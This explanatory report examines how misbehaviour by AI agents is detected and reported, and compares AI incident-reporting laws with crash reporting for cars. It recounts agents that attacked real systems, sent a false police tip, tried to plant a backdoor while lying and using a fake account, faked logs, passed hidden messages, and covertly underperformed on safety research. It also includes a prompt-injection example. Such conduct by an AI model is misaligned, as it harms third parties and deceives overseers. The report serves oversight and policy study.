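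He could not tell who had decided to attack him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post unprompted, but also noted that a person could easily tell an agent to write one. A month later, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) still said that the agent had "allegedly" done it.

The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which did not call for anything like what it did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore consider misalignment the more likely explanation. They may be right, but the owner had an obvious interest in showing that the agent acted alone, and could have given it other instructions in a separate message. Shambaugh's complaint established what happened to him, but not whether a misaligned agent or a malicious person was the cause.

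Maintainers of less popular software may be less able to complain. Axios reports that they fear a flood of submissions from agents, and that large projects have more people to handle one. A volunteer who closes 50 worthless proposals in an evening is unlikely to investigate one that looks strange.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Companies can also look for misbehaviour in the records of what their models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet.

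Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on July 30, 2026. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It had held this evidence for about seven months, and found it only because an outside reviewer was about to look at the records.

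Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search found all four known incidents. If it could detect only half of such incidents, it would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, so it probably detects most incidents of this kind. But Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, and an unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder to find. Claude might also miss the same things in other Claude models' work that it would miss in its own.

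A month later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about milder behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. It has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

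Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot ask the organisations whether they had noticed anything.

The press did identify one of them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the incident came to light about two months later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

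Philadelphia's police had the tip from the day it arrived, but it was labelled spam. That was sensible for a worthless message and kept detectives from wasting their time, but it also meant that nobody asked where the message came from. If an agent sent one false tip to each of 1,000 police departments, every department could correctly discard its own and none would see the pattern. The police could complain only because the company had come forward, and their complaint was about how long the company had taken.

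### What the software maintainer noticed in the British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but this time an outsider objected while it was happening. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

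Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent signs of danger.

*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real program because it had wrongly concluded that this would help it complete the exercise. The program, myNetwork, is a free tool for scanning computer networks, and its maintainer decides which changes to accept.

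AISI writes that a human maintainer caught the code and refused it. According to a later Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, raised the alarm first. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to when he came across the proposed change. He posted a public warning that it contained hidden malware.

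The agent denied it and used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to back itself up. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons" and confirmed that it was malicious.

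The maintainer therefore knew that the code was dangerous. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear how much the maintainer had noticed before Demir's warning, or whether they suspected that the author was an AI. Demir told Reuters, "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me."

Demir's complaint was prompt, public and correct about the malware, and it helped to stop the attack. But he had no reason to send it to AISI or Anthropic, because he didn't know that either was involved. GitHub, the website that hosts the project, suspended one of the agent's accounts over malicious material, and the agent appealed, SC Media reports. This would have looked to GitHub's staff like a routine dispute with a hacker.

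AISI found out separately on the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked. If the team had missed it, the only public record might have been of a failed attack by an unknown person. AISI is now checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

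The correct attribution was soon lost, even after AISI published its report. *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in the OECD's news-based monitor, wrongly says that a British government laboratory developed the AI.

The agent's own explanations would not have helped much either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

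Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, because a reviewer who trusted one might dismiss a real attack as a model playing along with a test. They recommend that evaluators treat the behaviour itself as important evidence, whatever the model believed. Demir had to judge by behaviour, since he could see only the code and the messages.

### Poor work that OpenAI's staff noticed

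OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes misbehaviour that consisted of not doing something, so there was no malicious code to find, as there had been in the British test. Staff who used the company's GPT-6 Astra model for safety research saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying that it was holding back. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this.

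To measure the effect, OpenAI compared the model's results on coding tasks that differed only in how the work was described. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as research to make AI more capable, which is good evidence that the description mattered. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

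The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. It would also have given staff something to object to or overrule. The gap in quality grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Staff could have learned almost nothing from a single failure. GPT-6 Astra left about 90 percent of the items unfinished when it was holding back and 84 percent when it was not, so an unfinished item was only about 1.07 times as likely when the model was holding back. A standard statistical test would need about 500 independent items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. Most customers don't have that many tasks or a matched set to compare them with.

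The staff noticed the problem sooner than those figures suggest they could have, because they looked at how the model approached its tasks as well as whether it succeeded. An expert who sees a model drop a promising approach for no good reason has much stronger evidence of a problem than someone who sees only that the task failed. A customer who used the model because they lacked the expertise would probably blame the failure on the difficulty of the task.

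### Who is left to object

Complaints played a different part in each of these cases:

| Case | First to notice | Delay | Did anyone complain? | Did they understand what had happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | The target | Hours or days | Yes, in public | Yes, except for who was responsible |
| Intrusions during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Seven months for the fourth | No complaint led to the discovery | Anthropic did, from transcripts |
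| False tip to the police | The tip reached the police, but Anthropic identified it | Two months | The police, about the delay | Not when the tip arrived |
| Malicious code in the British test | Demir noticed the malware, and AISI the agent | Up to three days | Demir, in public | He recognised the malware but not the AI |
| Poor work on safety research | OpenAI's staff | Unclear, though the gap began in training | Only employees were in a position to | Partly, as the cause is still unknown |

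These organisations chose to publish, so the cases are not a random sample of misbehaviour, and nobody can calculate from them how often complaints work. The cases do show what a person needs in order to complain usefully.

Someone whose emails disappear, or whom an agent insults in public, can object straight away. They know what they have lost and usually have some evidence. A company can learn a lot about this kind of misbehaviour by making complaints easy to file and asking users to attach the agent's log.

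Strangers whom an agent contacts may also object, but they are likely to mistake it for a spammer or a criminal and complain to the wrong organisation. Testers could reduce this problem by making their agents identify themselves and give an address for complaints. With such an address, the Philadelphia police could have asked Anthropic about the tip in July. But an agent that invents a German engineer will not reliably give its real address, so websites such as GitHub would also need a way to report suspicious accounts to AI developers. The developers could then check whether one of their models was responsible.

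When an AI deceives a user about the work it has done, the user can't object until something reveals the problem. If the first sign is software breaking months later, the user may have no reason to connect the fault with what the AI told them.

Customers may never complain about subtly poor work, because they get something usable and have no better version to compare it with. Having more users does not help, since none of them can tell that anything is missing. OpenAI found the gap in GPT-6 Astra's work by giving it the same kind of task under two descriptions. A developer can repeat this test for each new model without waiting for a complaint.

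## Legal duties to report AI incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published the misbehaviour they found in their own models. Another company could keep similar findings private, so several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. These reports could reveal harm that no victim has noticed, because they come from the organisations that hold the records. But the American laws cover very few kinds of harm, and a company can report only what it knows about.

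### What the laws require

California's law has been in force since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Kind of incident | Harm needed before the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury |
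| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

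Under this law, even an incident that kills 50 people counts as a catastrophe only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It and an Illinois law use the same definition of an incident (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

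The European Union's AI Act has a much broader definition. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Article 73 applies to AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring.

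Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets no fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds them. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
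| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services (urgent cases go to an appropriate authority, such as the police) | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No individual reports |
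| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing required |
| Code of practice | Companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same bodies | Nothing required |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the widest disruptions | National authorities | Nothing required |

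Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, few incidents have to be reported under Article 73.

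Researchers will learn little from the European reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

No regulator appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under these laws. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Mission Local reports that in August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none occurred, companies missed them, or companies decided the definition did not apply.

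Members of the public can also report incidents to California, through the same confidential portal that developers use (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). SB 53 requires the state to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

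Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but less certain view in July. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule about deception could apply. They thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. But they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and they doubted that one attack with limited damage showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

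Outside investigators later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much more likely that the incident involved deception. Their report came out in late August, after Snow had testified, so the state gave its answer before an important part of the evidence was public. The incident might still not meet the standard for catastrophic risk.

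The sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. To know whether it must report, a company has to know whether a model was deceptive and what this implies about future catastrophes, which are questions that an investigation should settle. Arnold and Llerena also argue that a report adds little when the harm is enormous, because the government will already know about it.

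OpenAI published its own account of the attack. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Voluntary disclosure is also incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, concludes that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

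A lower threshold would not have helped during the first days, however, because, KQED reports, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own tests. California's 15-day deadline starts counting when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets longer to report. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own intrusions, and none of these laws would have required it to report the intrusion before then.

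### One injury under each law

The retired man mentioned earlier was hospitalized with a bleeding stomach, a serious but not fatal injury, after a chatbot recommended ibuprofen. Suppose the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models.

If a user in California gets a bleeding stomach from following a chatbot's bad advice, the company has no duty to report his injury. Nobody stole the model, and it did not deceive its developer. The company did not lose control of it either, since the chatbot was responding to a request for advice. One injury is also far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries. Even if the same mistake put 1,000 users in hospital, the company would not have to report it, because it would not involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. The same will be true in New York from January.

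In France, Article 55 would probably apply. A stomach bleed that requires hospital treatment is serious harm to health, and under the code of practice the company would have 15 days to report it once it knew, or had good reason to suspect, that its model had contributed. Article 73 would not apply, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. If the same advice came from software sold as a medical device, that software might be high-risk.

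However, the company has to hear about the bleed first, and neither the man nor his doctor is likely to report it. Under the code, companies should look for incidents in places such as news stories and social media, and make it easy for users to report them, but these channels miss most harm. If the company learned of 2.5 percent of such injuries, the rate for malpractice claims in Utah and Colorado, and reported a third of those, as American hospitals did with the events they were required to report, the AI Office would hear of fewer than 1 in 100.

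Different rules apply to companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent child safety audits and lets children sue if they suffer actual harm from a violation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A California Legislature analysis written before the bill passed describes a public channel for complaints to the attorney general. That channel would help parents who already suspect the chatbot of causing harm.

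Another California law, SB 243, requires companion chatbot companies to send yearly figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. An early version described by the California State Assembly would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up in conversations. The final law requires them to report how often they referred users to crisis services. The figures will leave out users whose distress the chatbot failed to detect, so a fall in referrals could mean that fewer users are in danger or that the chatbot has become worse at detecting them.

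According to CalMatters (2025), critics object that SB 53 does not cover disinformation, discrimination, environmental damage, or systems that governments use to score people. SB 53 does not require any developer to report it when someone wrongly loses a benefit because of such a score, although this is a common kind of AI harm.

### Crash reports for automated driving

American regulators have more experience with cars. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in some conditions. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human remains responsible.

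A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash or whether it had switched itself off just before impact. This test is much easier to apply than California's test for deception, and investigators can use the resulting reports to work out the cause.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. Originally, companies had one day to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, or required a vehicle to be towed. They reported less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if a towed vehicle is the only criterion it meets, and the monthly reports leave out crashes with less than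 $1,000 of damage. Counts from before and after that date are therefore not comparable.

Some cars send data to the manufacturer over the mobile network after a collision. Manufacturers also hear about crashes from customers, police, journalists and lawyers, and the order requires them to act on what they learn from any of these sources. A manufacturer whose cars do not send data depends mainly on people coming forward, so its compulsory reports partly consist of voluntary complaints it has passed on.

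NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot showed how much even a well-connected manufacturer can miss. It began in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles or equipment at emergency scenes. By the time it closed in April 2024, investigators had examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives an earlier figure of more than 736.

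The investigators excluded 489 of the 956 crashes, for example because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or there was too little data. That left 467, or 49 percent. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The 49 percent is a rough estimate of the reports' positive predictive value, and probably an underestimate, since some of the crashes excluded for lack of data may have belonged with the 467.

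NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot on for which Tesla had received no data from the car. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can stop a car from sending data. More importantly, Tesla mostly received crash data when an airbag or a similar explosive safety device had gone off. Airbags go off in about 18 percent of police-recorded crashes in the United States. If Autopilot crashes were typical in this respect, a system that detected only airbag crashes would miss more than four in five of them. NHTSA concluded that Tesla did not know about all Autopilot crashes, or even all severe ones.

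Tesla could at least use airbag deployment as a signal that something had gone wrong, but a chatbot company has no such signal when a user stops typing and goes to hospital.

Companies can also report late or leave things out. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could detect the omission because the crash had happened in public and there was video.

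The reports still helped investigators see a pattern across hundreds of crashes. In December 2023, during the Autopilot investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software were still crashing.

### Why the counts need mileage

Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes that companies reported in about the first ten months of NHTSA's order. This does not show that its system was the most dangerous, because Tesla's drivers may have used it for more miles and its cars were better than most at transmitting crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA warned that it lacked the mileage data needed to compare companies.

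Even mileage is not enough if manufacturers learn of different shares of their crashes. Consider two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Actual crashes | 500 | 100 |
| Share of crashes the company learns about | 60% | 20% |
| Reported crashes | 300 | 20 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.15 | 0.10 |
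| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Company A reports 15 times as many crashes as Company B and 50 percent more per mile, although its cars actually crash half as often per mile. To compare the companies fairly, a regulator would also need to know how many crashes each one missed, which it could estimate by checking a sample of police records. It would have to compare similar roads too, because drivers use these systems heavily on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile.

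None of the AI laws in the table above requires companies to publish how much their systems are used, which is what mileage measures for cars. Without the number of conversations or agent tasks, California's yearly totals will be as hard to interpret as the first crash figures.

### What a report about an agent should contain

A report under SB 53 must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. An official could learn from such a report that an agent had leaked a customer's files without learning why it happened.

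Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need. They divide the causes of incidents into the way developers built the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and the agent's own errors in understanding or deciding. One incident can have all three. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's private files to a stranger, and obeys it:

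| Kind of cause | In this case | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's software did not filter out hidden instructions | System documentation, and access to the system for testing |
| Context | The web page contained the instruction, and the agent could read private files | Information about the agent's tools, and what the page contained |
| Agent's error | The agent treated text on a web page as an order from its user | The activity log, including any reasoning the agent wrote down |

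Each cause suggests a different remedy. The developer might improve the filter, the customer might restrict the agent's access to files, or further training might teach the model to ignore such text. Public incident databases seldom contain the records needed to choose a remedy, because logs and the model's written reasoning can be private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should put in its report from what it should keep and hand over if an investigator asks.

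Arnold and Llerena list similar gaps in what the public knew soon after the Hugging Face attack: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, how OpenAI had detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. The last question matters because OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators OpenAI invited examined only the period from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

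Logs can be unreliable, as the faked entries in the Hugging Face case show. Developers would need to store a copy where the agent cannot change it, and an investigator would want to compare that copy with records from the organisation that was attacked.

### Choosing who reports, and why

Governments can design a reporting system in many ways. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven choices. California's law can be described in their terms:

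| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Mostly learning, with fines for failing to report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, government bodies and others | Developers and the public report to a state agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | From a hidden flaw to a near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
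| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audits or regulatory action | Sharing within government and a yearly summary |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals need different designs. An engineer who wants others to learn from a near miss may keep quiet if the report could lead to a fine. They suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary one for people in the industry and one that lets citizens prompt a regulator to audit a company.

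They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study they cite estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in its database and added details to another 7 percent.

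That rate is far above those for malpractice claims or drug reactions, even though the FAA does not require anyone to report a bird strike. But bird strikes are unusually easy to report, because pilots, mechanics and runway staff may each see the evidence and nobody has to admit a mistake. Damage by an AI agent to a public website might come close to meeting these conditions, but harm from a private conversation with a chatbot does not.

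Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose combining three reporting channels under a common standard. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and professionals could report voluntarily, and the public could report through its own accessible system. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, much as transport safety boards investigate crashes.

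The channels could fill some of one another's gaps. In the ibuprofen case, if the man or his doctor reported the bleed, the agency could ask the company for his conversation and any others with similar advice. But the agency would need the legal power to demand those records, and someone would still have to suspect the chatbot first. Dixon and Frase found that existing databases classify harm so differently that researchers struggle to compare them, a problem that common definitions would prevent.

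### Cost, liability and trivial reports

Companies may object that reports take time away from fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice, a full report once the incident is over, and periodic reports for less urgent events. This seems reasonable for an attack that has already stopped, and the code of practice already allows companies to add detail after an initial report. A four-item report like California's can't cost a large developer much. The greater expense is monitoring models well enough to detect incidents.

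If a company tells a regulator that its model probably injured someone, the report could help that person sue. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but this does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the large developers to which it applies. A company that fears a lawsuit costing much more might be tempted to stay silent, or to avoid investigating closely enough to discover that it has a duty to report.

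Arnold and Llerena worry about the same incentive in risk assessments. If a company has to disclose only what its assessments find, it can disclose less by assessing less. They recommend setting minimum standards for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. Anonymity would reduce the fear of lawsuits but prevent outsiders from comparing companies.

Confidentiality also makes incident reports less useful. Some secrecy is justified, because a report might describe a software flaw that criminals could exploit. But companies can use it to withhold details that would help outsiders. NHTSA publishes its crash reports with the manufacturers' names, but Tesla has had the written descriptions of its crashes removed as confidential business information, so researchers can count those crashes without being able to read what happened.

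A low threshold could also overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that roughly 4 million American conversations in 2025 included a bad reply about self-harm. If companies had to report each one and officials spent ten minutes on each report, reading them all would take more than 330 people a full year, and the urgent cases would be hard to find.

For common harms, a regulator could ask for the total number of cases, the number of conversations they came from, and a random sample to check. It could require individual reports only for serious injuries and unexpected behaviour, such as a model escaping its test environment. NHTSA's crash-reporting order similarly gives companies days to report a crash that puts someone in hospital, but lets them report minor damage to a robotaxi monthly.
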